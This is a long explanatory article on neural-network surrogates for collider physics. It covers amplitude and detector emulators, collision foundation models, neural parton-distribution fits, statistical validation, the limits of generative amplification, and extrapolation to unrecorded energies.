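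Many surrogates also estimate their own error. The network returns a prediction ℓ_θ(x) for the logarithm of the squared amplitude at the momenta x, along with an expected error σ_θ(x), and training minimises

L = (ℓ_θ(x) − ℓ(x))² / 2σ_θ(x)² + log σ_θ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the exact value. A large σ_θ makes the first term small but the second term large. For a single point, the loss is lowest when σ_θ equals the actual size of the error, so the network has a reason to report a large error where it predicts badly. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, tested several ways of learning such uncertainties and found that all of them picked out numerical noise and gaps in the training data.

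In *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, Bahl, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate for two gluons that produce a pair of top quarks and a Higgs boson. They used 80,000 points to train it to predict the ratio of the second term of the expansion to the first, and tested it on another 100,000. The median error was 0.0069 per cent, but the mean was 0.21 per cent, about thirty times larger, because the network did much worse at a small number of points. About 88 per cent of the least accurate points they examined lay in two regions, where a top quark travels close to the beam direction and the amplitude changes steeply.

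They then moved part of the training sample to the regions where a first network had done badly. This cut the mean error for the first term of the expansion from 0.055 to 0.023 per cent. For the second term, the improvement from 0.21 to 0.15 per cent was within the variation between training runs. A surrogate for pairs of Higgs bosons had few training points at low energies, and its worst predictions there were wrong by about a hundred times the true value. Replacing 10,000 of its 80,000 training points with low-energy ones reduced the largest errors nearly a thousandfold.

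The number of outgoing particles also limits accuracy, as Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, show with a simple argument. Suppose that the network fits a straight-line approximation around each training point. If D points fill a space of d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks as D^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line approximation grows as the square of that distance, so the squared error of the network falls as

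squared error ∝ D^(−4/d), with d = 3n − 4

for n outgoing particles, the same number of dimensions as in the integral for the cross section. Ten times as much data should therefore reduce a typical error by a factor of 2.5 for three outgoing particles, but only by 1.5 for five. Real networks can do better than this estimate, because they fit curves as well as straight lines, and in the tests it held as a lower limit on the improvement. The processes that most need a surrogate are thus also the hardest to learn.

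Beccatini and colleagues get around some of this by leaving more of the work to theory. They start from the approximation behind parton showers, which gives the amplitude for n particles as the amplitude for n − 1 particles times a known factor F. Their network supplies only a correction c_θ:

Aₙ ≈ c_θ × Aₙ₋₁ × F

Here Aₙ is the squared amplitude for n outgoing particles. The correction varies much less than the amplitude and is easier to learn. For the Z with four gluons, the mean error was 0.37 per cent. The network takes only 20 nanoseconds per event. Nearly all the time is spent computing the exact amplitude with three gluons, which limits the speedup to a factor of about 13. Applying the relation twice, so that the exact amplitude is needed only for two gluons, makes the calculation about eight times faster again but raises the error to 0.47 per cent.

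In a full event generator, Beccatini and colleagues used the surrogate where its estimated error was small enough and the exact amplitude elsewhere. This made event generation up to 20 times faster and kept all distributions accurate to about 1 per cent. They argue that such an error is tolerable even in the worst case. If every amplitude were 1 per cent too high, so would be every predicted rate, but a calculation that stops at the first term already has an uncertainty of around 50 per cent in the total rate and at least 10 per cent in the shapes of distributions.

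Physicists can also use a surrogate without accepting any of its errors. Herrmann, Janßen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating multijet-merged event generation with neural network matrix element surrogates*, changed the step in which a generator keeps or rejects candidate events. The program first computes an approximate weight s with the surrogate and keeps the candidate with probability s/w_max, where w_max is the largest expected weight. Only for the survivors does it compute the exact weight w, and it keeps those with probability (w/s)/x_max, where x_max is the largest expected ratio of w to s. The overall probability is

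(s/w_max) × (w/s)/x_max = w/(w_max x_max)

The surrogate's weight cancels, so the events follow the exact theory, and a poor surrogate slows generation without distorting the result. An event that exceeds one of the two assumed maxima counts as more than one event to compensate. For Z bosons with up to six jets, the method cut the total generation time by more than a factor of ten.

This method still requires computing the exact amplitude at least once for every event it keeps. For the third term of the expansion, even that is often too slow, and physicists would then have to rely only on the surrogate and its estimated error.

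### Detectors

The slowest part of simulating the detector is usually the calorimeter, whose dense layers stop most particles and measure their energy. One energetic particle sets off a shower of thousands of others, and Geant follows each of them. A surrogate takes the type, energy and direction of the incoming particle and generates the energy deposited in each cell, without following the shower.

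In the CaloChallenge, which began in 2022, physicists compared 31 such models on four sets of Geant showers, with a few hundred to tens of thousands of cells per shower. The organisers compared histograms of many quantities and trained classifiers to tell generated showers from Geant showers, since classifiers can find differences that no single histogram shows. The most realistic showers tended to come from models that build up a shower in many small steps, as flow matching does, but these models also tended to be slower.

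ATLAS already uses networks in its production software. Its fast simulation, AtlFast3, replaces Geant with fitted formulas and generative networks in the calorimeters, but keeps Geant for the tracking detectors around the collision point. The networks are adversarial, like those Choi and Lim used for complete events, but each simulates only the showers of one type of particle in one slice of the detector.

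Parnassus also replaces the reconstruction software. It takes the particles that enter the detector and generates the list of particles that the experiment would have reconstructed. *An AI-based Detector Simulation and Reconstruction Model for the ALEPH Experiment* (Lo, Kobylianskii and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ALEPH, a detector at LEP, the electron–positron collider that occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000. Physicists have begun to reanalyse the ALEPH data, but few fully simulated events are public, and the original software is hard to get running again.

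Lo and colleagues trained Parnassus on about 805,000 simulated decays of the Z boson to quarks and tested it on another 57,000. They compared it with Delphes, a widely used program that approximates a detector's response with simple formulas for efficiency and resolution. Parnassus was closer to the full simulation for single particles, jets and whole events. Its jet distributions agreed with the full simulation's to within a few per cent, except in sparsely populated regions. It also misidentified particle types about as often as the full simulation did, whereas Delphes deviated systematically.

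The test events came from the same process as the training events, so the comparison gives little evidence of how Parnassus would handle other processes. The comparison was also with ALEPH's simulation, not its recorded data. The paper gives no timings.

Godi and colleagues do the same job with a method from language models, for events in the CMS detector. A first network compresses each particle into a list z of 16 numbers. The program looks for the closest entry in a table of 8,192 such lists and subtracts it from z, then looks up the remainder in a second table, and so on through four tables:

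rₘ = rₘ₋₁ − eₘ, with r₀ = z

Here eₘ is the entry chosen from table m, and rₘ is what remains after that step. Four code numbers, or tokens, represent the particle and allow about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, compared with 8,192 in OmniJet-α. A transformer then reads the tokens of the particles that enter the detector and predicts those of the reconstructed particles one after another.

They trained versions with 10 million to a billion parameters on up to 16.6 million simulated events, either pairs of top quarks or energetic jets. When each event was used only once, the loss followed the formula

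L = L∞ + (A N^(−0.24) + B U^(−0.35))^2.4

to within about 1 per cent on average. N is the number of parameters, U is the number of training events, and L∞, A and B are constants from the fit. A lower loss also meant more accurate physics. The table gives the distance between generated and fully simulated distributions, defined as the average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one to obtain the other. Both quantities are measured relative to the particles that entered the detector. The last row compares two independent samples from the full simulation, which differ only by chance.

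| Sample | Missing transverse momentum (GeV) | Jet transverse momentum (%) | Events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 22.9 | 7.1 | 265 |
| 97 million parameters | 4.6 | 2.1 | 73 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| Full simulation, second sample | 0.5 | 0.09 | – |

For missing momentum, the largest model still differs from the simulation by about four times as much as chance would explain, and for jets by eleven times as much. For the number of particles in an event, the difference is no larger than chance would explain. The largest model is more accurate than the smallest but 22 times slower on the same graphics processor.

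### Models of whole events

Surrogates for amplitudes and detectors each do a single job, whereas a foundation model is a network that physicists train once on a large, general sample and then adapt to many tasks with little further training. EveNet is a foundation model for complete collisions. Its 500 million training events were simulated with the standard chain of programs, in which MadGraph calculates the amplitudes, Pythia simulates the shower and hadronisation, and Delphes simulates the detector.

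According to *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, EveNet first learned to fill in particles that the training program had hidden. In a second stage, it also learned to sort events into ten Standard Model processes and to infer particles' momenta from the other particles in the event. The simulation that produced the events provided the labels for this stage. The training ran on 512 graphics processors, and its main benefit is that later analyses need less training data.

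One test of EveNet was a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two hypothetical light particles, each of which decays into two bottom quarks. Physicists measure how much a selection of events helps by dividing the share of signal it keeps by the square root of the share of background it keeps. EveNet scored 4.1 on this measure, and the same network without pre-training scored 1.6. With only 10,000 training events, EveNet scored 1.7, slightly more than the network without pre-training scored with 300,000.

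EveNet's developers also tested it on recorded CMS collisions by searching for the Υ among muon pairs surrounded by other particles. They retrained the network on 10,640 events with masses on either side of the Υ, used it to generate the expected background at the Υ mass, and trained a classifier to find differences between this background and 1,692 recorded events. The Υ appeared with a significance of 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 for an earlier method and 1.5 without pre-training. Pairs of muons with the same charge, which can't come from an Υ, showed no excess.

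The result is good evidence that what a network learns from simulated events can be useful for real ones. But this search estimated its background from recorded events, so the simulation did not have to be accurate in detail. EveNet's developers have not yet tested how it performs when the simulation differs substantially from the data.

A larger model of this type may follow. On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model" and train it on billions of simulated LHC collisions. CERN calls it the first foundation model for collider physics, although physicists had already used that term for OmniJet-α and EveNet. The new model is meant to reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate future detector designs. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics*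 (2026) adds that the partners gave no timeline or budget.

Reconstruction starts from the detector's signals and works back to the particles, the reverse of forecasting. The model would replace the specialised algorithms that now do this in stages. Physicists would still need the Standard Model and an event generator to produce the collisions it trains on.

### Errors that a surrogate inherits

The difference between a surrogate and nature has two parts:

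surrogate − nature = (surrogate − simulation) + (simulation − nature)

The accuracy figures for amplitude and detector surrogates all measure how closely the network matches the program it replaces. More training data or a larger network can improve that match, but can't correct errors in the program itself. For example, one of the two programs in ATLAS's recent Higgs analysis gave a rate for Higgs production from gluons that physicists had to multiply by 1.5 to match a longer calculation. A perfect surrogate for that program would predict a third too few of these Higgs bosons. Testing it on more events from the same program would not reveal the problem, because those events would have the same fault.

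For the same reason, close agreement with a simulation is no evidence that physicists could do without the theory behind it. It shows that a network can store the results of a calculation in a form that is quick to use, but the calculation had to come first. Bahl, Braun and colleagues, for instance, built a version of their surrogate for Higgs pairs that takes the top quark's mass as an input. It remains accurate when the mass changes because they trained it on amplitudes calculated from the theory for masses between 130 and 190 GeV. Recorded collisions could not have supplied those examples, since the top quark has only one mass in nature.

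A surrogate could be evidence against the need for theory only if it correctly predicted something that its training calculations got wrong, and nothing in its training favors such corrections. A network has to learn from measurements to correct the theory's errors.

### Unknown functions inside a known equation

In some parts of the chain, networks learn from measurements while theory supplies the equations around them. In the longest-established example, the NNPDF collaboration has fitted parton distributions with neural networks for about two decades. Physicists can't calculate these distributions precisely enough, but they know that in the factorisation formula the distributions multiply the partonic cross section σ̂ᵢⱼ, which is calculated from the amplitude.

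NNPDF writes each unknown function at a low starting scale μ₀ as

fᵢ(x, μ₀) = Aᵢ x^(−αᵢ) (1 − x)^(βᵢ) NNᵢ(x)

where NNᵢ(x) is an output of the network. The factor (1 − x)^(βᵢ) makes the distribution vanish at x = 1, because no parton can carry more than all of the proton's momentum. The factor x^(−αᵢ) allows a steep rise at small x, and the network supplies the rest of the shape. Before NNPDF, physicists usually chose a formula with a few free parameters for that shape, and the choice could bias the result.

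Theory then takes the functions from μ₀ to the scale of each measurement:

μ² ∂fᵢ(x, μ)/∂μ² = Σⱼ ∫ₓ¹ (dz/z) Pᵢⱼ(z) fⱼ(x/z, μ)

The splitting functions Pᵢⱼ(z) describe how often a parton of kind j produces one of kind i that carries a fraction z of its momentum. Physicists calculate them from QCD. The theory also fixes some totals. The momentum fractions of all partons must add up to one,

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ x fᵢ(x, μ) dx = 1

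and a proton must contain exactly two more up quarks than up antiquarks. The fitting program chooses some of the constants Aᵢ so that these conditions hold whatever the network does.

No one can measure fᵢ directly, so the network has no target values to learn from. The program puts its output through the evolution equation and the factorisation formula, obtains a predicted cross section Tₙ for each measured value Dₙ, and minimises

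χ² = Σₙₘ (Dₙ − Tₙ)(C⁻¹)ₙₘ(Dₘ − Tₘ)

where the matrix C contains the experimental uncertainties and their correlations. The gradient of χ² passes back through the theoretical formulas to the parameters of the network. NNPDF4.0, from 2021, fits more than 4,600 measurements this way with a network of only 763 parameters. The collaboration repeats the fit on many copies of the data, each with random changes of the size of the experimental errors, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

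The opacity of the network matters little here. Its individual parameters are as hard to interpret as ShellFlow's, but together they give a few functions of one variable, which anyone can plot and compare with those of other groups. These functions also have a fixed meaning in the theory, so physicists can combine the gluon distribution with a different σ̂ᵢⱼ to predict the production of a particle that no one has yet observed. They can't separate ShellFlow's single distribution into parts that can be reused this way.

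The method depends on the equations being right. NNPDF calculates σ̂ᵢⱼ from the Standard Model, so if an unknown particle changed some of the measured cross sections, the fit might absorb part of the change into the parton distributions. Fitting the same functions to thousands of different measurements reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Hadronisation is harder to treat in this way because physicists have no equation for it. Two groups have instead trained networks to imitate the existing models. The MLhad project began with the Lund string model, training a network on string breaks generated by Pythia. The HadML project did the same for cluster decays in Herwig, another event generator. The first versions of both networks were surrogates, so they had the same weaknesses as the models they copied.

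Training on real hadrons is harder because a detector records only the final particles, not which break or cluster produced each hadron. Both groups therefore compare complete events. HadML trains its network against a second network, a discriminator, as Choi and Lim did. MLhad keeps the string model's breaks but learns how much more or less often each kind should occur. The first demonstrations of both methods used simulated events in place of data, so the groups could check their results against a known hadronisation model.

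With real data they will not have that check, and the network could learn to compensate for errors in the parton shower, because the measured hadrons depend on the shower as well as on hadronisation. Its predictions would look right at the collision energy of the training data. But the amount of radiation in the shower changes with energy, so the compensation would no longer fit at another energy, and only measurements at that energy would expose the error.

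## Testing a learned forecast and the limits set by sample size

To decide whether a learned forecast is as good as theory, physicists have to compare both with the same recorded events. Simulated events never match the data perfectly, so a network only has to come as close as they do. The tests of ShellFlow make only half of this comparison, because they compare generated events with recorded ones but not with simulated ones. They also rely mostly on histograms of one or two quantities at a time, which can agree even when the events are wrong.

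### Distances between histograms

In *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, Kato and colleagues attach three numbers to each comparison. One is the Wasserstein distance,

W₁ = ∫ |F_real(x) − F_gen(x)| dx

where F(x) is the share of events with a value below x. This is the same average shift by which Godi and colleagues compared generated and simulated distributions. The other two numbers compare histograms bin by bin. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of real and generated events in bin i, the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity are

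SKL = ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

BC = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

BC is the share of events that would have to change bins. All three numbers are zero for a perfect match.

The different measures don't always favour the same model. In the two-pass tests by Kato and colleagues, the version of ShellFlow without the second loss had a Wasserstein distance (W₁) of 1.59 GeV from the real muon-pair spectrum, better than the full version's 1.78 GeV, even though only the full version produced the J/ψ and Υ peaks. This happened because W₁ depends on how far events are from where they should be. Moving 1 per cent of all events out of a peak by 0.3 GeV adds at most 0.003 GeV to W₁, while moving the same share by 100 GeV at high mass can add 1 GeV. The bin-by-bin measures favoured the full version, with a BC of 5 per cent against 9 per cent.

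None of these numbers would reveal a wrong correlation between quantities that no one has plotted together. Suppose someone took recorded Z decays and swapped the second muons at random between events. Every histogram of a single muon's energy or direction would stay the same, but the two muons in an event would no longer come from the same Z, and the peak at 91 GeV in the pair's mass would disappear. Physicists know to plot that mass, so they would notice. But eight particles have at least 24 energies and angles, which form 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, too many to check one by one.

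### Training a classifier to find the differences

Physicists therefore train a second network, a classifier, to tell generated events from real ones using all their quantities at once. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, call this the gold standard in high-energy physics. The classifier receives equal numbers of real and generated events and returns a number D between 0 and 1 for each. The loss is −log D for a real event and −log(1 − D) for a generated one, so events near a point x contribute on average

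−p_real(x) log D − p_gen(x) log(1 − D)

where p_real and p_gen are the densities of real and generated events. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_real/D = p_gen/(1 − D), and therefore

w(x) = p_real(x)/p_gen(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x))

An output of 0.8, for example, means that real events are four times as common as generated ones at that point. For a good generator, nearly all values of w lie close to 1. If there is a tail of large values, the generator makes those events too rarely, and physicists can look at what they have in common.

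The area under the curve (AUC) often summarises the test. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real event a higher output than a randomly chosen generated one. It is 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart and 0.5 if it can only guess. Conventional simulations also give values above 0.5. *FETA* (2022) reports values of 0.57 to 0.60 for a simulation against a sample that stands in for LHC data. After a network had adjusted the simulated events to resemble that sample, the values fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. This kind of comparison could show that a network is better than the simulation, although this network started from simulated events.

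A score of 0.5 can also mean that the classifier failed to learn. To check, Diefenbacher and colleagues suggest weighting each generated event by w and filling the histograms again. If they still differ from the real ones, the classifier is unreliable. The classifier also needs the right inputs. ShellFlow's four-lepton peaks disappear only after cuts on lepton isolation, which is part of the conditioning, so a classifier given only energies and directions might miss the fault.

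Rare events barely affect the AUC. If a generator left out a fraction f of the real events and matched the rest exactly, the AUC would be 0.5 + f/2, because the classifier could identify only the missing events. Leaving out all fifty or so selected Higgs decays in ShellFlow's training sample would raise the AUC to about 0.50000003.

A perfect score also does not show whether the generator adds anything to its training sample. A program that stored its training events and returned each one once would pass, because those events follow the true distribution.

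### Generating more events than the training sample

A generative network trained on N events can produce any number of new ones. If the generated events describe the true distribution better than the N training events do, physicists call this amplification. Fast simulation depends on amplification, because without it the generated events would be no more precise than the training sample.

Suppose that 100 training events come from a bell curve of width 1. Their average typically misses the true mean by 1/√100, or 0.1, so the network learns a curve centred on the wrong value. Generating a million events then only gives a more precise estimate of that wrong value. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) describes this as the training sample's statistical error becoming a systematic error in the generated sample.

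Later in 2020, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues showed in *GANplifying Event Samples* that this argument doesn't cover every use of the events. They drew 100 points from a curve with two humps as training data for an adversarial network, the type Choi and Lim used. They then divided the true curve into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal probability and measured how far the share of generated points in each interval was from the true share. Ten thousand generated points were as accurate as 150 to 500 points drawn from the true curve, and the gain was largest for the narrowest intervals.

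But each generated point carried much less information than a true one. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a set of lecture notes, describes a version of this test in which the first 100 generated points carried as much information as the training points, and the next 900 added only as much as another 100 true points. Butter and colleagues also found that an ordinary fit using the correct formula, with five free parameters, did better than the network. The fit was worth about 300 to 1,000 points.

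*Calomplification* (2022), which applied the same idea to showers in a calorimeter, confirms the objection that a network can't improve an estimated mean. But it found gains of more than a factor of 50 for fine details of the correlations between shower properties.

Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, work through a case that shows why the gain depends on the question. Let I be the true share of events in some region. A generator's estimate of I has the average squared error

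I(1 − I)/n_gen + σ²_model

The first term comes from chance and shrinks as the number of generated events n_gen grows. The second comes from what the generator learned wrongly, and it stays. A sample of true events has only the first kind of error, so the generator's unlimited output is worth

n_equiv = I(1 − I)/σ²_model

true events, and the amplification factor is G = n_equiv/n_train, where n_train is the number of training events.

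In their example, the generator is a bell curve of known width, with its mean fitted to the training events. For the share of events between 0 and 0.5 widths above the true mean, I(1 − I) is 0.155 and σ²_model is 0.0022/n_train, which gives G ≈ 70. For the share of events above the true mean, G is only π/2, or about 1.6, and for the mean itself there is no gain. The gain is larger for the narrow interval because an error in the mean moves many events across the centre but hardly changes the number in that interval. The rest of the gain comes from assuming the shape of the curve.

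Stricter definitions of amplification allow less of it. *Sample Amplification* (2019) considers a bell curve in d dimensions with an unknown mean and requires that the enlarged sample pass for a sample of true events. It proves that no procedure can meet this requirement and turn n events into more than about n + cn/√d, where c is a constant. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) uses histograms and gives a higher limit of n_train^1.5, so a hundred training events could yield at most a thousand. But Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that reaching this limit means accepting coarser bins.

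### Gains and losses for simulated collisions

In these early tests, physicists needed to know the true distribution, or have a very large sample from it, to measure the gain. Bahl and colleagues developed two methods that avoid this. The averaging method trains several networks and uses the spread of their answers for a region as σ_model. The differential method uses a classifier that sees every quantity in the event. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the classifier's scores for generated and real events. For two samples of n₁ and n₂ events from the same distribution, chance alone gives an average gap of

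0.87 √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The number of real events at which chance would produce the generator's gap is n_equiv.

They applied both methods to simulated pairs of top quarks, using about 500,000 training events without additional jets and 200,000 with four additional jets. All three networks used flow matching. L-GATr and LLoCa have the symmetry of special relativity built in, while the third is an ordinary transformer. The table gives the differential factors G from the paper's appendix, for all events and for those whose top pair has a mass between 2,000 and 2,200 GeV.

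| Network | No extra jets, all events | No extra jets, high mass | Four extra jets, all events | Four extra jets, high mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 12 |
| L-GATr | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 10 |
| LLoCa | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.01 | no upper limit |

The paper's main text gives rounder values, such as about 0.1 for the two symmetric networks over all events without extra jets, and about 5 for high masses with four jets. The numbers without extra jets are more reliable because Bahl and colleagues checked them against 8 million independent events. They had no such sample for four jets. "No upper limit" means only that the gap was smaller than chance would produce.

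Over all events, every factor is far below 1. The best result without extra jets is 0.03, which means that unlimited output from the network describes complete events no better than 15,000 of the 500,000 training events would. For the ordinary transformer, the equivalent is 200 events. So current generators can add precision to a particular bin while losing most of the information in the sample as a whole.

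### Where smoothness fails

Any gain has to come from an assumption, since the training events contain a fixed amount of information. For a generative network, the assumption is roughly that the density varies smoothly between training events. Diefenbacher and colleagues compare this with finding the lowest point of a parabola from ten data points. A fitted parabola gives a much more accurate answer than the lowest of the ten points, because the person fitting it has assumed the right shape. Smoothness is a weaker assumption than a formula, but it helps in the same way where the density is in fact smooth.

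The assumption that the density is smooth is false at a narrow peak. If the training sample has too few events to reveal the peak, a smooth fit misses it, and generating more events won't recover it. Rare tails cause a related problem because they contain few events to constrain the fit. When Bahl and colleagues trained networks on points scattered around a ring, the amplification factor was 2.6 in a well-populated region. It fell below 1 in the outermost region, which held 5 per cent of the points, and close to zero when they repeated the test in four dimensions.

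Amplitude surrogates do much better in the tails. Bahl and colleagues trained one on a million events in which Z bosons were produced with gluons. Only three of those events had a Z with a transverse momentum between 700 and 800 GeV, but the surrogate estimated the rate in that range as accurately as about 60,000 events would, a factor of 20,000 more. The stricter differential method gave a factor of 2,670. Training points outside the tail help determine the function there, and physicists have a reason to trust its smoothness because they know from theory that the amplitude has no structure finer than peaks a few GeV wide.

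Physicists have no such guarantee for recorded collisions. Diefenbacher and colleagues accept amplification for well-understood simulations but warn that "one cannot simply amplify experimental measurement data", which probably contains features no one knows about. A generator trained like ShellFlow can therefore give a smooth description of common events in the data, but the extra events it generates are not evidence about rare ones, which are often what physicists built the collider to find.

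### Fifty Higgs decays among 780 million events

The Higgs boson shows how large this problem is. The public data from 2015 and 2016 amount to 36 fb⁻¹, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *13 TeV 2025 Data* (2025). With the total cross section of 55.7 pb and the branching fraction of 1.24 in 10,000 from the earlier count, the expected number of Higgs decays to four leptons is

55.7 pb × 36,000 pb⁻¹ × 0.000124 ≈ 250

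At the 21 per cent efficiency of the 2020 ATLAS analysis, about 53 of them would pass the selection, along with about 28 background events of similar mass. That is roughly one selected decay for every 15 million training events. ShellFlow was trained in batches of 32,768 events, so about one batch in 500 contained a selected decay.

These few events are enough for physicists who know what to look for. The Particle Data Group's *Other H Production Properties* lists a 2017 ATLAS measurement that used the same amount of data and the same decay, and included the distribution of the Higgs bosons' momenta. ATLAS physicists knew from theory to select four leptons in two pairs, and they had simulated the signal and the background. Nothing in ShellFlow's training gave one four-lepton event in 15 million more weight than any other event.

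The number of events would limit the precision of even a network that learned everything in the sample. The total of 53 signal and 28 background events varies randomly by about √81 = 9, so an estimate of the Higgs rate from these events alone has an error of about 17 per cent. Reducing that to 5 per cent, the uncertainty of the theoretical prediction, would take about twelve times as much data.

Theorists can calculate the same rate without any recorded Higgs decays to four leptons. They need the mass of the Higgs boson, which experiments can also measure from its decays to two photons, and the gluon distribution and the strength of the strong force, which are measured in other processes. Before the Higgs was discovered in 2012, theorists had calculated the rate for a range of possible masses. The precision of the calculation doesn't depend on how often the decay occurs, whereas the relative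 error of a count falls as one over the square root of the number of events.

### How theory and networks state their errors

Physicists can separate the errors in a theoretical prediction by source. CERN's *SM Higgs production cross sections* (2019) gives a cross section of 48.6 pb for Higgs production from two gluons, with errors of +4.3 or −6.5 per cent from the theoretical calculation, 1.9 per cent from the parton distributions and 2.6 per cent from the strength of the strong force. Physicists therefore know which calculation or measurement would reduce each error.

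The theoretical part is not a statistical error, though, because no one can repeat the calculation leaving out a different random set of terms. Slides from the LHCHXSWG (2017), the LHC's working group on Higgs cross sections, interpret a nearly identical error in two ways. In the first, the true value is certain to lie between 6.7 per cent below the predicted value and 4.6 per cent above it. In the second, the error follows a bell curve with a width of 3.9 per cent, which is 6.7 divided by √3, the standard deviation of a flat distribution extending 6.7 per cent either way. The choice between them is a convention, and the omitted terms could be larger than either allows.

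Physicists usually have to estimate a network's error from the spread of several answers. They can train several networks from different random starts, or on different random selections of the training events, and compare the results. They can also use a Bayesian network, which replaces each parameter with a bell curve and draws a new set of parameters for each sample it generates. Such estimates can work well. In the outermost region of the ring, for example, the spread of the Bayesian network correctly predicted no amplification.

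An ensemble of networks can't reveal a fault that all its members share. If ten networks with the same design all smooth over the Higgs peak, their predictions will agree closely on a spectrum that lacks the peak. Physicists can test the stated errors by checking, for example, whether 68 per cent intervals contain the true value 68 per cent of the time. That requires a large independent sample, which fast simulation is supposed to make unnecessary and which may not exist for rare processes.

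Kato and colleagues estimated ShellFlow's errors from five samples, all generated by the same trained network. The spread of the samples therefore includes the noise from generation but not the variation between training runs. The position of the Z peak varied by only 0.05 GeV across the samples, far less than its shift from the recorded peak.

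## Forecasting beyond the recorded data

ShellFlow's training data included about fifty selected Higgs decays, so the network had a chance to learn the peak it missed. Physicists also need forecasts for conditions that no one has recorded, such as a higher collision energy, a detector still being designed or a particle no experiment has found. More collisions recorded under the old conditions don't supply these forecasts, which have to rest on something that stays the same when the conditions change.

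A new detector doesn't change the collisions, so physicists who use an event generator only have to change the detector simulation. ShellFlow's events include the effects of the ATLAS detector. According to *Learning Standard Model structure from LHC data with Riemannian flow matching*, they even reproduce two gaps for tau leptons, about 25 to 28 degrees from the beam, where the central and end sections of the calorimeter meet. These gaps would be in different places in another detector.

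### Higgs production at 8 and 13 TeV

The LHC collided protons at 8 TeV in 2012 and at 13 TeV from 2015. The theoretical forecast for this change is easiest to follow for two gluons that turn into a Higgs boson and nothing else. Their combined energy must then match the Higgs mass m_H exactly, which fixes the product of their momentum fractions at x₁x₂ = m_H²/s. To lowest order, the factorisation formula becomes

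σ(s) = σ₀ τ ∫_τ¹ (dx/x) g(x) g(τ/x), with τ = m_H²/s

Here g is the gluon distribution and σ₀ comes from the amplitude. The collider's energy enters only through τ, which falls from 0.000244 at 8 TeV to 0.0000925 at 13 TeV. Two gluons with equal shares then each carry 0.96 per cent of their proton's momentum, instead of 1.56 per cent. A proton holds more gluons at smaller shares, so the rate rises.

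*High precision determination of the gluon fusion Higgs boson cross-section* (Anastasiou, Duhr and colleagues, 2016) carries the calculation to the fourth term. It gives a cross-section of 21.42 pb at 8 TeV and 48.58 pb at 13 TeV, which is 2.27 times as large at 1.6 times the energy.

HERA had already measured the structure of the proton at momentum fractions (x) well below 1 per cent, so the theory lets physicists predict collisions at energies beyond the recorded data by interpolating in x rather than extrapolating in collider energy.

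Theorists can also make such forecasts before the data exist. *Inclusive Higgs boson cross-section for the LHC at 8 TeV* (2012) appeared in February of that year, before the LHC had run at that energy and before anyone had found the Higgs boson. *Measurement of the total and differential Higgs boson production cross-sections* (2022) reports that ATLAS later measured a total of 33.3 pb at 8 TeV, with an error of about 5.6 pb. If gluon fusion makes up the same share of the total at 8 TeV as at 13 TeV, the prediction is about 24.5 pb, and ATLAS's result is higher by 1.6 times its error. The agreement at 13 TeV is closer. The CMS Collaboration found 53.4 ± 3.5 pb against a prediction of 55.6 ± 2.5 pb in *Combination and interpretation of differential Higgs boson production cross sections* (2025). ATLAS's *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026) puts the overall event rate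 at 0.99 times the prediction, with an error of 5 per cent.

ShellFlow has no input for the collision energy. Adding one would not help, because every training event has the same collision energy, 13 TeV, so training could not reveal the effect of changing it.

### Training at several energies

The best reply is to train a network at several energies and give it the energy as an input. Calmon Behling, Krüger and colleagues (2026) did this in *DNN predictions for pp reference pT spectra at unmeasured √s*, using data from ALICE, the LHC experiment that specialises in collisions of heavy nuclei. Physicists compare those collisions with proton collisions at the same energy, but sometimes no one has recorded proton collisions at that energy. The network takes an energy and a transverse momentum and returns the number of charged particles with that momentum. The researchers trained it on 46 measured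 values at each of five energies from 2.76 to 13 TeV.

No collider has reached 27 TeV, so the group trained the network on simulated values at the five ALICE energies and tested it on simulated spectra from 1.5 to 27 TeV. Between the training energies, the predictions were as precise as on the training data. Outside that range, accuracy fell with distance and was worst at 1.5 TeV, although the network's uncertainties generally covered the errors.

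The group then trained the network on the real measurements and predicted spectra at energies such as 9.62 TeV, which physicists need for recent collisions of protons with oxygen. At momenta above 3 GeV, the predictions agreed with QCD calculations. Above about 0.9 GeV, they differed from those of the event generator Pythia, as did a simple power-law fit to the same data. ALICE had previously found similar differences between Pythia and measurements, so the network is probably more accurate than Pythia here. However, the network predicts only a single smooth curve, while Pythia simulates whole events. Calmon Behling and colleagues also added training points from a power law for momenta above 10 GeV, so the network did not learn that part of the curve from the measurements alone.

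Nuclear physicists report similar results. In *A deep learning approach for predicting multiple observables in Au+Au collisions* (2025), a network trained on gold collisions at several energies fills in spectra at energies where none were measured. *Neutron Double-Differential Cross Sections for Spallation Reactions from an ANN Model* (2026) describes a network that predicts the neutrons a fast particle knocks out of a nucleus. The paper reports good agreement at three new energies (597, 1,000 and 1,500 MeV) but not at a fourth, 3,000 MeV, and limits its claim to energies near the training range.

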